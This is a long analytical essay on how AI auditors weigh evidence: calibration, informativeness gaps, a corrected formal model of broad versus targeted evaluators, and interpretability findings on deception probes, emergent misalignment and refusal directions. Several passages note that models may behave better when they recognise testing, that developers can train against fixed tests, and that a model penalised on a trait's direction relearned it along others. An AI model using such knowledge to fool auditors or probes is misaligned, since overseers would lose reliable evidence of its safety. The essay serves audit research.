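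The figures also depend on the mix of models in the population. With equal numbers of dangerous, repairable and sound models, the soundness check explains 75% of the variance and the repairability check explains none. If only 1% of models are sound and the rest are evenly divided, the soundness check explains 8% and the repairability check 85%. A fact that was highly relevant for last year's models may therefore matter much less for this year's.

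The results also depend on the scale. Suppose there are again equal numbers of each kind of model, and we add a "danger check" that shows whether a model is dangerous. If a repairable model counts as 0.9, the danger check explains 99% of the variance and the soundness check 33%. If it counts as 0.1, the two figures swap. In *Information and the dispersion of posterior expectations*, Brandt, Drees and colleagues (2014) found this problem in two widely used ways of ordering signals by dispersion. Their rankings can change when the states are rescaled, even if the states stay in the same order. This is a good reason for AI auditors to ask about definite properties, such as whether a model has a particular flaw, instead of an overall safety score with an arbitrary scale.

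### Recalibrating verdicts before comparing them

So far the evaluator has drawn the right conclusion on average. Real evaluators often don't, and overconfidence alone can make their verdicts spread widely. Suppose an auditor relies on test B but reports a 5% or 95% chance that a model is sound, when the correct figures are 30% and 70%. The reported evaluations have a variance of 0.20, which is more than test A would justify.

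The remedy is to *recalibrate* the verdicts by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of the outcome among all the cases that received it. The auditor's 95% becomes 70%, the 5% becomes 30%, and the variance drops to 0.04. This is connected to the Brier score, the mean squared error of stated probabilities, which splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − variance of the recalibrated verdicts + Var(y).

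The calibration error is the mean squared distance between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. For this auditor the sum is 0.0625 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.2725. If an evaluator's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, the calibration error is zero and the formula reduces to the variance identity above.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues used recalibration to find out what people had learned from an AI system. They asked 300 novices to estimate the probability that a white blood cell in an image was cancerous, before and after seeing the predictions of a classifier that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected, more confident probabilities, and a third saw only yes-or-no answers.

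The group that saw the cautious probabilities became less overconfident, and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The other two groups barely changed. In the average curves that Hegeman and colleagues fitted, a stated 90% in the first group corresponded to a true frequency of about 68% beforehand and about 76% afterwards.

This group's raw answers became less extreme, apparently without losing information. After recalibration, the later judgments in all three groups were a mean-preserving spread of the earlier ones, but only barely, with no obvious difference between the groups. The participants seem to have learned how confident to be in general, but not which cells deserved more confidence. This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on comparing curves by eye, but the accuracy results suggest the same conclusion.

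Recalibration requires cases with known answers, and having too few can make an evaluator look more accurate than they are. In the extreme case where each stated probability occurs only once, every recalibrated verdict is 0 or 1, and the evaluator appears perfectly accurate. Hegeman and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting a smooth curve for each participant and partly pooling the data across participants.

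### The informativeness gap

Recalibration measures how much information an evaluator's verdicts contain. But a regulator who receives a verdict of 95% may have no record of the auditor's past mistakes and may act on the verdict as stated. With the overconfident auditor above, the regulator would approve half of all models, and 30% of those would be flawed. The regulator's average payoff would be −1 per model, compared with 0 for approving nothing.

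In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang propose a measure for people who take stated probabilities at face value. The *informativeness gap* of one predictor over another is the largest payoff advantage the first offers over the second in any decision problem, with payoffs scaled so that no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. Each predictor has its own gap over the other.

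For calibrated predictors, the gap is twice the largest difference between their S(t) curves. The decision problem with the largest advantage always has a V-shaped payoff with its corner at some threshold, and a V is equivalent to two hinges plus a straight line. The gap is 0.2 for A over B and 0 for B over A, since A dominates B. It is 1/6 in both directions for C and D. Blackwell's order cannot rank A and C, but the gap is 0.23 for A over C and only 0.05 for C over A. Someone who doesn't know what the verdicts will be used for therefore has good reason to choose A.

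If the predictors are miscalibrated, Feng and colleagues add a correction to S(t). The correction sums the stated probability minus the actual frequency over all statements at or below t, weighted by how often each occurs. With this correction, the overconfident auditor has a gap of 0.2 over someone who always answers 50%, but that person has a gap of 0.25 over the auditor. So for some decisions the person who always answers 50% is the better adviser, even though only the auditor has real information.

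Feng and colleagues tried the measure on four language models that forecast rain and Bitcoin prices. Exact dominance was rare, but in more than 80% of the 60 comparisons, at least one of the two gaps was no larger than about 0.05. On whether Bitcoin would rise by at least $100, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had almost identical Brier scores of 0.283 and 0.284. Both did worse than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. The two gaps were 0.118 in Gemini's favour and 0.042 in GPT-4o mini's.

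They also found that standard recalibration methods can make forecasts less useful. With temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor, the original forecasts had an advantage of more than 0.05 in nearly half of the cases. With histogram binning, which gives all forecasts in the same range one shared value, they had an advantage that large in about 30%. Binning can merge forecasts that should lead to different responses, which is a garbling. Temperature scaling keeps different forecasts distinct, but a single factor may correct the probabilities at one threshold and distort them at another.

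An evaluator needs only pairs of stated probabilities and outcomes to estimate the gap, and doesn't have to work out the true frequency behind each statement first. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes about four times as many. If auditors give one verdict on each frontier model, there are too few models to supply enough pairs. It is more practical for auditors to make many smaller, checkable predictions, such as whether a model will insert a security hole in a particular situation.

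## A model that sets breadth against relevance

Iakovlev and Liang compare the broad evaluator with the targeted one in a formal model. They circulated the paper in 2024, and it has a two-page entry in the 2025 proceedings of EC, a conference on economics and computation.

The paper concludes that if there are many covariates, and the person being evaluated doesn't know how they bear on the type, the number the evaluator sees matters more than how someone picks them. This is largely right, but the proof contains an error that matters when someone picks the covariates with the result in mind.

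### The set-up

In the model, n covariates describe a person. The *standard* covariates, which both evaluators see, have a well-understood meaning. The others are *nonstandard*, with little historical data on what they predict. In Iakovlev and Liang's example, an employer knows that good grades go with good work but has no idea what a large number of social media followers predicts. In an AI audit, the developer takes the person's place. Scores on long-established tests might be standard covariates, and the details of one company's training process might be nonstandard ones.

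The broad evaluator sees a share b of the nonstandard covariates, and the targeted evaluator sees at most a smaller share h. The set that the broad evaluator sees does not depend on the person's covariates or type. It can be the same for everyone or drawn at random each time.

The targeted evaluator learns about the person through a conversation, which is hard to model. Iakovlev and Liang replace it with the best case for the person. Of all the sets H with at most hn covariates, the evaluator sees the one that gives the person the highest payoff u. The most the person can gain from this is the *value of context*:

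v = max over H of u(ŷ(H)) − u(ŷ(∅)),

where ŷ(∅) is the evaluation based on the standard covariates alone. No real conversation can do better, whether the evaluator chooses the questions or the person volunteers facts and the evaluator takes them at face value. If the broad evaluator still gives the person a higher expected payoff, the person should prefer the broad evaluator however the conversation would have gone. To show that the person should prefer the targeted evaluator, Iakovlev and Liang use the worst case instead.

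The person knows their own covariates but not the function f that turns covariates into types. For example, a patient may realise that a scan of their kidney contains signs of disease without knowing what the signs are. The person therefore averages over all the functions they consider possible. The evaluators know f, or at least the averages they need from it.

### What the person believes about the function

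The results depend on two assumptions about these beliefs. To keep the notation simple, suppose there are no standard covariates, so there are N = 2ⁿ combinations of covariates, with types Y₁, …, Y_N.

*Exchangeability* means that all ways of reshuffling the types among the combinations are equally likely. Formally, (Y₁, …, Y_N) has the same joint distribution as (Y_π(1), …, Y_π(N)) for every permutation π. Under this assumption, the person doesn't know whether a covariate is good or bad news, or which covariates affect the meaning of which others.

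Exchangeability is a stronger assumption than it may seem. With two covariates, six functions give type 1 to two of the four combinations and type 0 to the other two. The type can equal the first covariate or its opposite, equal the second covariate or its opposite, or depend on whether the two match, in either direction. Exchangeability makes all six equally likely. With ten covariates, about 4 × 10³⁰⁶ functions give type 1 to exactly half of the 1,024 combinations, and only 20 of them depend on a single covariate. Almost all the others have no pattern that anyone could describe.

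*Constant unpredictability* means that adding covariates doesn't change how uncertain the types are overall. If n grows to n′, the list of types becomes longer, but its first 2ⁿ entries have the same joint distribution as the whole list had before. The extra covariates only give more ways to describe the same unknown. Iakovlev and Liang defend this assumption by pointing out that algorithms for credit scoring and healthcare use millions of covariates and still leave a lot of uncertainty.

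Both assumptions hold if the type of each combination is an independent draw from the same distribution, such as a coin toss between +1 and −1. By de Finetti's theorem, every other case is a mixture of cases like this, so proving the results for independent draws is enough. Exchangeability fails if the person knows that higher values are good news, or that exactly one covariate matters. The true function can still be simple under exchangeability, as long as the person doesn't expect it to be.

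AI developers and auditors know that some behaviors, such as inserting security holes, are more likely to be a bad sign than a good one. The assumption that both are equally likely is more plausible for the things auditors understand least, such as the activation of an arbitrary unit inside the model.

### An example with two covariates

Iakovlev and Liang illustrate the value of context with two covariates, and the targeted evaluator may see one of them. In their example, each of the four types is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the person's covariates are (1, 1), and their payoff is the evaluation.

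If the evaluator sees the first covariate, the evaluation is the average of the two types that match it, f(1,0) and f(1,1). If they see the second, the evaluation is the average of f(0,1) and f(1,1). If they see neither, it is the average of all four types. The person gets the highest of these three evaluations.

| f(1,1) | f(1,0) and f(0,1) | Probability | Highest evaluation, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
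| +1 | At least one is +1 | 3/8 | 1 |
| +1 | Both −1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| −1 | Both +1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| −1 | One of each | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 | Both −1 | 1/8 | −3/4 |

In the third row, showing either covariate would give an evaluation of 0. But if f(0,0) is also +1, which happens half of the time, the person can get 1/2 by showing nothing.

Weighting the last column by the probabilities and summing gives 3/8 + 1/32 − 3/32 = 5/16. The expected evaluation without covariates is 0, so the expected value of context is 5/16. This is a large gain, given that no evaluation can exceed 1.

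### Why the value of context vanishes

With more covariates there are more sets to choose from, which helps the person. But each evaluation is then an average over more types, so the evaluations lie closer together and there is less to gain from choosing among them. Iakovlev and Liang's Theorem 1 shows that, under the two assumptions, the second effect dominates and the expected value of context approaches zero as n grows. This is true for every person, any share h below 100%, and any payoff that doesn't jump as the evaluation changes.

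For independent draws, the proof goes as follows:

1. A set of k covariates matches 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations, so the evaluation is the average of that many types. Even the largest allowed set leaves an average over m = 2ⁿ⁽¹⁻ʰ⁾ types.
2. The number of allowed sets, K, is at most 2ⁿ.
3. The averages overlap, because the same type can appear in many of them. Replacing the shared types with fresh, independent draws can only raise the expected maximum.
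4. Shortening every average to m types makes the averages more variable. This raises the expected maximum again, because the maximum is a convex function.
5. For large n, the averages behave like normally distributed variables. The expected maximum of K such variables grows only with the square root of log K, and log K grows at most in proportion to n. Meanwhile m grows exponentially, so the expected maximum shrinks to the population average.
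6. The same argument applies to the lowest evaluation. Since no available evaluation is then far from the average, no available payoff is far from what the person would get if the evaluator saw nothing extra.

Suppose types are again +1 or −1 and the targeted evaluator sees up to half of the covariates. With 20 covariates there are 616,666 sets to choose from, and every evaluation is an average over at least 1,024 types. The expected value of the highest evaluation is at most 0.16. With 40 covariates there are about 619 billion sets, but each average covers at least a million types, and the upper bound falls to 0.007.

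The gain also vanishes for the person who benefits most. Iakovlev and Liang show this by taking the maximum over all people as well as all sets. This maximum covers up to 3ⁿ evaluations, but log 3ⁿ still grows only in proportion to n.

Theorem 1 is about the average over all the functions the person considers possible. For some of these functions, context is decisive, as in the earlier example where the type depends on whether the first two covariates match. The theorem implies that such functions are rare under exchangeability.

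Iakovlev and Liang also suggest treating the standard covariates as the inputs to an algorithm, and the value of context as the most the algorithm's prediction could change if a human supervisor added further relevant facts. The equivalent in an audit would be a human expert adding a few observations to the results of a fixed set of automated tests. If the expert's observations were exchangeable, they would rarely change the verdict by much.

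### When the person should prefer the broad evaluator

Theorem 2 compares the two evaluators under a third assumption, that the person's expected payoff is the average of φ(ŷ) for some smooth curve φ. If φ is strictly convex, so that the person gains from an accurate evaluation, then with enough covariates the broad evaluator gives a higher expected payoff than the targeted evaluator does even in its best case. If φ is strictly concave, the targeted evaluator gives a higher expected payoff even in its worst case.

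A person with a convex payoff has two conflicting interests, since they want the evaluator to see more covariates and also more relevant ones. According to the theorem, the number of covariates eventually matters more. Iakovlev and Liang give a condition for how many are enough:

(b − h)n − ½ log₂ n > log₂ C,

where C is twice the steepest slope of the payoff curve divided by its smallest curvature. They calculate that 14 covariates suffice when the targeted evaluator sees 10% and the broad evaluator 90%.

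### An error in the rate

These rates are too optimistic. The following recalculation is not from the paper.

The error is in step 5 of the proof. If the types have variance 1, an average of m independent types has variance 1/m and standard deviation 1/√m. Nobel (2023) explains in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the expected maximum of K normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log K), with natural logarithms. Iakovlev and Liang give the correct variance in a lemma, but in the next step they multiply by it instead of by the standard deviation. Their upper bound is 2√(log K)/m, which is far too small when m is large.

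A small case confirms this. With 11 covariates of which the evaluator sees at most one, there are 12 sets, counting the empty one, and m is 1,024. The printed limit is 2√(log 12)/1,024, or about 0.003. If types are +1 or −1 and the person can choose only between showing the first covariate and the second, the higher of the two evaluations averages about 0.012, which is already above that limit. With all 12 sets to choose from, the average is about 0.035, which is below the corrected limit of √(2 log 12)/32, or about 0.07.

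Theorem 1 still holds, because 1/√m also shrinks exponentially. Nobel's limit doesn't require the variables to be independent, and his general version gives the same figure for averages of coin tosses, so the proof no longer needs steps 3 and 4. The limits of 0.16 and 0.007 given earlier for 20 and 40 covariates come from this version.

Theorem 2 is affected more seriously. Evaluations based on many covariates lie close to the population average μ, where the payoff curve is approximately

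φ(μ + z) ≈ φ(μ) + φ′(μ)z + ½φ″(μ)z².

The broad evaluator's set is independent of the person, so z averages zero and only the last term contributes, averaging about ½φ″(μ) × 2⁻ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵇ⁾. For the targeted evaluator, someone picks the set that maximizes the payoff, so z doesn't average zero. If the slope φ′(μ) is not zero, the middle term contributes a gain about the size of the standard deviation, 2⁻ⁿ⁽¹⁻ʰ⁾ᐟ², multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. The slope can be positive or negative, so the proof must bound deviations in both directions. *upper and lower tails gaussian maxima* (2017) shows that this changes the formula little, only replacing K with 2K.

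The broad evaluator's gain shrinks more slowly than this only if 1 − b is less than (1 − h)/2, which means that

b > (1 + h)/2.

If the targeted evaluator sees 10% of the covariates, the broad evaluator must see more than 55%, not just more than 10%. If the slope at μ is zero, the middle term vanishes and b > h is enough.

The theorem can fail when the shares don't meet this condition. Suppose there are 20 covariates, the payoff is (1 + ŷ)², and types are +1 or −1. A broad evaluator who sees ten covariates raises the expected payoff by 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. A targeted evaluator who sees two raises it by about 0.0019, even if the person can choose only between showing the first pair and showing the second. If both shares stay fixed, the targeted evaluator's advantage grows with n.

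The case with 10% and 90% survives but needs more covariates. The corrected condition is

(b − (1 + h)/2)n − ½ log₂ n > log₂ C,

so the factor in front of n falls from 0.8 to 0.35. If 14 is the smallest number that meets the original condition, C is between about 375 and 628, and the corrected condition first holds at 32 to 34 covariates. Such a high C describes a payoff curve that is almost straight, for which accuracy hardly matters. With the more strongly curved payoff (1 + ŷ)², the broad evaluator is already well ahead at ten covariates, with a gain of 0.5 from nine of them. The best choice of a single covariate gains only about 0.1.

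### Two meanings of "targeted"

The correction matters because people can choose a "targeted" set of covariates in two ways. They can pick good predictors before knowing what those will show in this case, as an auditor does when asking for the training record because such records often explain suspicious scores. Or they can look at the results first and pick the covariates that lead to the verdict they want, as a developer does when it reads all its records and hands over the most flattering ones.

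The example with two covariates shows the difference. The table assumes that the evaluator takes whatever they see at face value. The true type averages 0.

| What the evaluator sees | Average evaluation | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always the first covariate | 0 | 0.50 |
| The covariate that predicts better across all four combinations | 0 | 0.375 |
| Whatever gives the highest evaluation | 0.3125 | 0.594 |

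Picking the better predictor improves accuracy without biasing the evaluation. Picking the most favourable result raises the average evaluation by 5/16, although the average type is still 0. The evaluator is then less accurate than if they had always looked at the first covariate, but more accurate than if they had seen nothing.

The value of context measures only selection by someone who already knows the type, even if the payoff is accuracy itself. Iakovlev and Liang also apply their theorem to a person whose payoff is the negative of the squared error. The best case is then the set of features that brings the evaluation closest to the true type, and only someone who already knows the type can pick that set. An employee who knows that a model is flawed might steer an auditor to the evidence in this way, but an auditor who is still trying to find out whether the model is flawed cannot select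 evidence this way.

For an auditor who doesn't know the answer, the original condition b > h turns out to be right. Under exchangeability, k covariates chosen in advance explain on average

(2ᵏ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 1)

of the variance of the type. This is roughly 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾, so a set with a share h of the covariates gains on the order of 2⁻ⁿ⁽¹⁻ʰ⁾. That is the variance of the evaluation, which is far smaller than its standard deviation. A broad evaluator explains about 2⁽ᵇ⁻ʰ⁾ⁿ times as much, and this factor grows without limit whenever b exceeds h.

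Choosing the set cleverly hardly changes this. Even if the targeted evaluator knows f completely and picks each question based on the earlier answers, every evaluation they can reach is still an average over at least m types, and there are at most 3ⁿ such evaluations. It follows that, with types of +1 and −1, no way of asking questions can reduce the expected squared error by more than about (2.2n + 3.4)/m. The additional factor grows only in proportion to n, so the broad evaluator still does better if there are enough covariates.

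The next table applies this to the case with 20 covariates, of which the broad evaluator sees half. Without any covariates, the expected squared error is about 1.

| Evaluator | Covariates seen | Reduction in expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 | 0.00098 |
| Targeted, a pair fixed in advance | 2 | 0.000003 |
| Targeted, the best possible questions | 2 | At most 0.0002 |
| Targeted, the better of two pairs, picked by someone who knows the type | 2 | About 0.0019 |

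The broad evaluator beats any targeted evaluator who doesn't know the answer, but loses to someone who knows it and has only two pairs to choose from.

### How little either evaluator learns

All the figures in this table are tiny. Even the broad evaluator, who sees half of the covariates, explains only about 0.1% of the variance. In the formula, the explained share depends on how many covariates are missing, regardless of the total. An evaluator who misses one covariate explains half of the variance, one who misses two explains a quarter, and one who misses ten explains about 0.1%.

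A broad evaluator with 90% of the covariates therefore does well when there are 20, missing only two and explaining 25% of the variance. When there are 100, the broad evaluator misses ten and explains almost none of it. The targeted evaluator, with 10 of the 100, explains about 2⁻⁹⁰ of the variance. By Theorem 2, the broad evaluator is better here, but neither evaluation would be worth paying for.

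Almost all the functions the model allows have no pattern, and in such functions a single missing covariate can reverse what all the others indicate. In real audits, partial evidence is often quite informative, like the safety test and the training record in the earlier example. Real types must therefore depend on covariates in a more orderly way than exchangeability suggests, and the comparison between broad and targeted evaluators can have a different result when a few known features provide most of the information.

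Under the formula, each extra covariate roughly doubles the explained share, so the last one adds about as much as all the earlier ones together. Strangely, an auditor who relied on it and paid the same price for every covariate would buy either nearly all of them or none. The model leaves costs out, apart from the two limits on how many covariates the evaluators can see. A fair comparison for an audit would give both evaluators the same budget. A thousand automated tests may cost less than a week of a specialist's time, or a single test may require more computing power than the auditor has.

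### What the model leaves out of AI audits

The broad evaluator's advantage depends on knowing the correct average type for every combination of covariate values they might see. Ten yes-or-no covariates require 1,024 such averages, and 20 require more than a million. There are far too few frontier models to estimate them, so the evaluator would be *overfitting*, or treating accidents of a few past cases as general rules. Suppose an evaluator has seen one earlier model with the same combination and assumes that the new model has the same type. If the covariates explain very little, this evaluator's expected squared error is about twice that of someone who ignores the covariates and predicts the population average. The evaluator could avoid this by assuming that the type depends on the covariates in some simple way, but under exchangeability they would have no reason to.

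A targeted evaluator needs far fewer averages for any one case, an advantage that isn't included in the model. But they still need to know which covariates to ask for, and they have to learn this from the same few models.

The model also assumes that evaluators make good use of everything they see. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested this for language models that judge whether requests and replies are safe. Information explaining the user's request consistently improved the judges' performance on one set of prompts but made no significant difference on another. Completely irrelevant information had little effect on most of the judges. This is mildly encouraging for broad evaluation, but the results also show that additional context does not always help an evaluator.

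Bias is harder to deal with. In the model, every covariate is accurate and the evaluator knows what it implies. A real test can be wrong in a way the evaluator doesn't suspect, and many tests can be wrong in the same way. If an AI model behaves well whenever it recognises that it is being tested, a thousand tests may all make it look better than it is. An evaluator who treats them as separate pieces of evidence becomes more confident but no more accurate.

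Both evaluators in the model estimate the same type, but in practice evaluators with different access often measure different things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several automatic ways of judging whether AI agents have completed their tasks. One method uses the correct final state and the required actions, another uses only part of the answer key, and an AI judge can work without an answer key. The paper does not put them on a single leaderboard because it considers them solutions to different problems. Someone comparing a broad audit with a targeted one should first check that both address the same question.

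Finally, the people in Iakovlev and Liang's model cannot change their covariates, but a developer can train an AI model to do well on any test it expects. A fixed list of tests, the same for every AI model, makes this easy, and adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the developer knows them all. Auditors could avoid some of this without giving up breadth by drawing their tests from a large pool that the developer hasn't seen. This fits the model, since Iakovlev and Liang's results hold equally if the broad evaluator's covariates are a fresh random selection for each person.

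## When a few features carry the signal

Exchangeability makes breadth valuable partly because no small set of features is very informative about the type. An auditor often knows more than exchangeability assumes. Iakovlev and Liang describe several kinds of knowledge that can keep the value of context large no matter how many covariates there are, and some of them give a targeted evaluator the advantage.

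### When a short list is enough

Suppose only a share r of the covariates affects the type, and exchangeability holds among these. The targeted evaluator can see a share h of all the covariates. According to Iakovlev and Liang's Proposition 2, the expected value of context still vanishes if h is smaller than r. If h is at least r, the evaluator can see every relevant covariate, and the value of context typically stays large.

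The boundary lies there because only hidden relevant covariates make the evaluation worse, each by halving its variance. The proof contains the same error as the proof of Theorem 1, but correcting it doesn't change the boundary.

In the earlier case with 100 covariates, neither the broad evaluator who saw 90 nor the targeted evaluator who saw ten learned anything useful. If only ten covariates are relevant, a targeted evaluator who sees those ten knows the type exactly. A broad evaluator who sees a random 90 gets all ten only 33% of the time and explains about 59% of the variance on average.

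Iakovlev and Liang conclude that a signal concentrated in a few covariates favours the targeted evaluator, while one spread over many favours the broad evaluator. They add that the better evaluator for a given problem can change. For example, an algorithm may diagnose an illness from features of a scan that nobody can describe, so no short list conveys them. If researchers later identify what the algorithm responds to and define it as a new feature, a short list may be enough.

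An evaluator may also know what certain covariates mean. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. In a numerical version, the type is uniform between −1 and 0 if the first covariate is 0, and uniform between 0 and 1 if it is 1. Seeing a 1 moves the evaluation from 0 to 1/2, and this covariate alone explains 75% of the variance. Once the evaluator has every covariate with a known effect, the original result applies to the rest, and choosing among them gains very little.

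Knowing only the direction of an effect is less helpful. In Iakovlev and Liang's Example 11, the type is

y = U × (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n,

where U is an unknown number between 0 and 1, so a 1 is always good news. The average type is 1/4. Someone whose covariates are all 1 can raise their expected evaluation to 3/8 by showing half of them, whether there are 20 covariates or 20 million.

All the covariates have equal weight, so this gain does not come from relevance, and an accurate evaluator would want more of them. The known direction mostly helps people who want to look better than they are. A developer with equal numbers of 1s and 0s could show only the 1s and also get 3/8 from a trusting evaluator, although its true type averages 1/4.

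### When hidden factors swamp what the evaluator sees

Iakovlev and Liang also give a more abstract condition under which the value of context vanishes, one that doesn't assume exchangeability or even that the evaluator updates correctly. First, averaged over the functions the person considers possible, the evaluation after any disclosure must equal the population average, so the person can't expect any particular fact to improve the evaluation. Second, as the number of covariates grows, the variance of the evaluation after any allowed disclosure must shrink faster than 1/K, where K is the number of sets of covariates the person could disclose.

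The second part means that the hidden factors must far outweigh anything a single disclosure reveals. This is enough because the highest of K evaluations exceeds the average by at most the square root of the sum of the K squared deviations. The expected sum is at most K times the largest variance, and this bound goes to zero.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the basic model, the value of context vanishes if the targeted evaluator sees any share of the covariates below 100%, but the condition holds only if that share is less than about 23%. The condition fails when the type equals a single covariate, because seeing that covariate reveals the type even if all the others stay hidden. An auditor can apply the same check to a particular risk by asking whether any short list of facts would be enough to assess it, regardless of everything else about the model.

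### A comparison with 20 features

Suppose a model has 20 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent. A targeted evaluator sees the three most relevant features, and a broad evaluator sees ten chosen at random. The table shows how much of the variance in the type each evaluator's features explain on average.

| What the type depends on | Best three | Random ten |
|---|---|---|
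| The sum of three features | 100% | 50% |
| Three features, with every pattern equally likely | 100% | 33% |
| Whether an odd number of three features is present | 100% | 10.5% |
| The sum of all 20 features | 15% | 50% |

In the first row, each relevant feature explains a third of the variance, and the broad evaluator sees each one half of the time. In the third row, known as parity, any two of the three relevant features are useless without the third. Ten features chosen at random include all three with probability (10 × 9 × 8)/(20 × 19 × 18), or 10.5%, and otherwise the broad evaluator learns nothing. The evaluator would need 17 of the 20 features for a better than even chance of seeing all three.

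The targeted evaluator can win the first three comparisons with imperfect knowledge of which features are relevant. If each of their three picks is relevant with probability p, they explain a share p of the variance in the first row and beat the broad evaluator when p is above 50%. With parity they need all three relevant features. If the picks are independent, they get all three with probability p³, which exceeds the broad evaluator's 10.5% when p is above about 47%. In the last row, no choice of three features does as well as ten.

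### Where knowledge of relevance comes from

An auditor can most easily tell which features are relevant from a theory of how the model could fail. Anyone who understands that models can memorise test questions will ask whether the training data contained them, without first searching through thousands of records.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested how much it helps to know what kind of deception to look for. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained each probe by giving the model Gemma 2 9B contrasting instructions, one honest and one deceptive, then tested it on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

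A probe trained with a generic instruction to be deceptive averaged 0.689, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on a dataset of lies told under pressure. The 0.797 average is somewhat inflated because Natarajan and colleagues picked each probe after seeing the results. But in further tests on synthetic data, where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probes also often beat the generic one. They recommend that organisations choose probes based on the threats that worry them.

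Evaluators can also learn which features matter from past failures. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then measured how much bad data this took, and found mild misalignment when 75% of the code examples were insecure or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. An auditor who knows this has good reason to ask what share of the fine-tuning data was wrong, even when evaluating behaviour unrelated to that data.

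The same researchers, at OpenAI, also found relevant features by searching broadly inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, few of them active at once. Their search went as follows:

1. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.
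3. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly, to find out what it represented.

One feature, named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. The feature also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test, becoming clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment.

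### Whether someone has to search broadly first

This result is good evidence that an evaluator can need broad access to learn which narrow access is enough. It is hard to imagine anyone picking the right feature out of 2.1 million by theory alone. The parity example is a smaller case of the same problem. No single feature or pair gives any information about a model's type, so an evaluator without a theory has to check all 1,140 sets of three. If the evaluator knows the types of 20 past models, the chance that any wrong set fits them all is only about 0.1%. But this check requires all 20 features for each of those models, as well as their types.

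Once one group has found the relevant features, other auditors could in principle take a few measurements instead of repeating the search. How well this works depends on whether the findings carry over to other models, and some evidence suggests they do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that earlier work found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space, meaning nearly the same weighted combination of activations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful training strengthened the same kinds of features in every model it examined, including features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and empathy.

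The second of these papers also shows that a search leaves much work to do. The researchers sorted by hand the 200 features that had changed most in each direction. Most had no obvious connection to alignment, and about 30 candidates per model remained for further tests. Even a feature with a worrying label may mean little. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, argues that the existence of safety-relevant features is unsurprising, and that it is more interesting to ask when they become active.

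An auditor searching broadly also needs to know what to look for. Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew about the misbehaviour, that a grader could easily detect it, and that they were comparing a model before and after a short, narrow round of training. They repeated the first step using only the training data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. But they don't know how to do the second step, the causal test, for a misbehaviour nobody has identified. In that case, an auditor with full access to 2.1 million features would have a long list and no way to tell which features matter.

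The features the search finds can also go out of date, especially if a developer trains against them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model for a trait's known direction, and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. An auditor who kept checking the original direction would have seen a false improvement. The paper's own method, which removes the direction completely instead of penalising it, held up through a second round of training, but the earlier result is still a reason to repeat the broad search from time to time.

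### How concentrated safety-relevant properties are

Early research suggested that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. As *Minionese* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing this direction stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Two papers from 2025 complicated this. One found families of directions that can control refusal. The other distinguished refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

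Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to saying that a question is incomplete. Each had its own direction, and most pairs of directions were only moderately similar. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were unanswerable for other reasons. Joad and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder and found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of specialised ones. Steering the model worked best with about ten of these features. Fewer gave unstable results, and more added noise.

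*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found a dominant direction shared between refusing because a request is unsafe and refusing because the model doesn't know the answer. What the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge-based refusals better than the reverse, so the cases an auditor studies first may affect how widely the findings apply.

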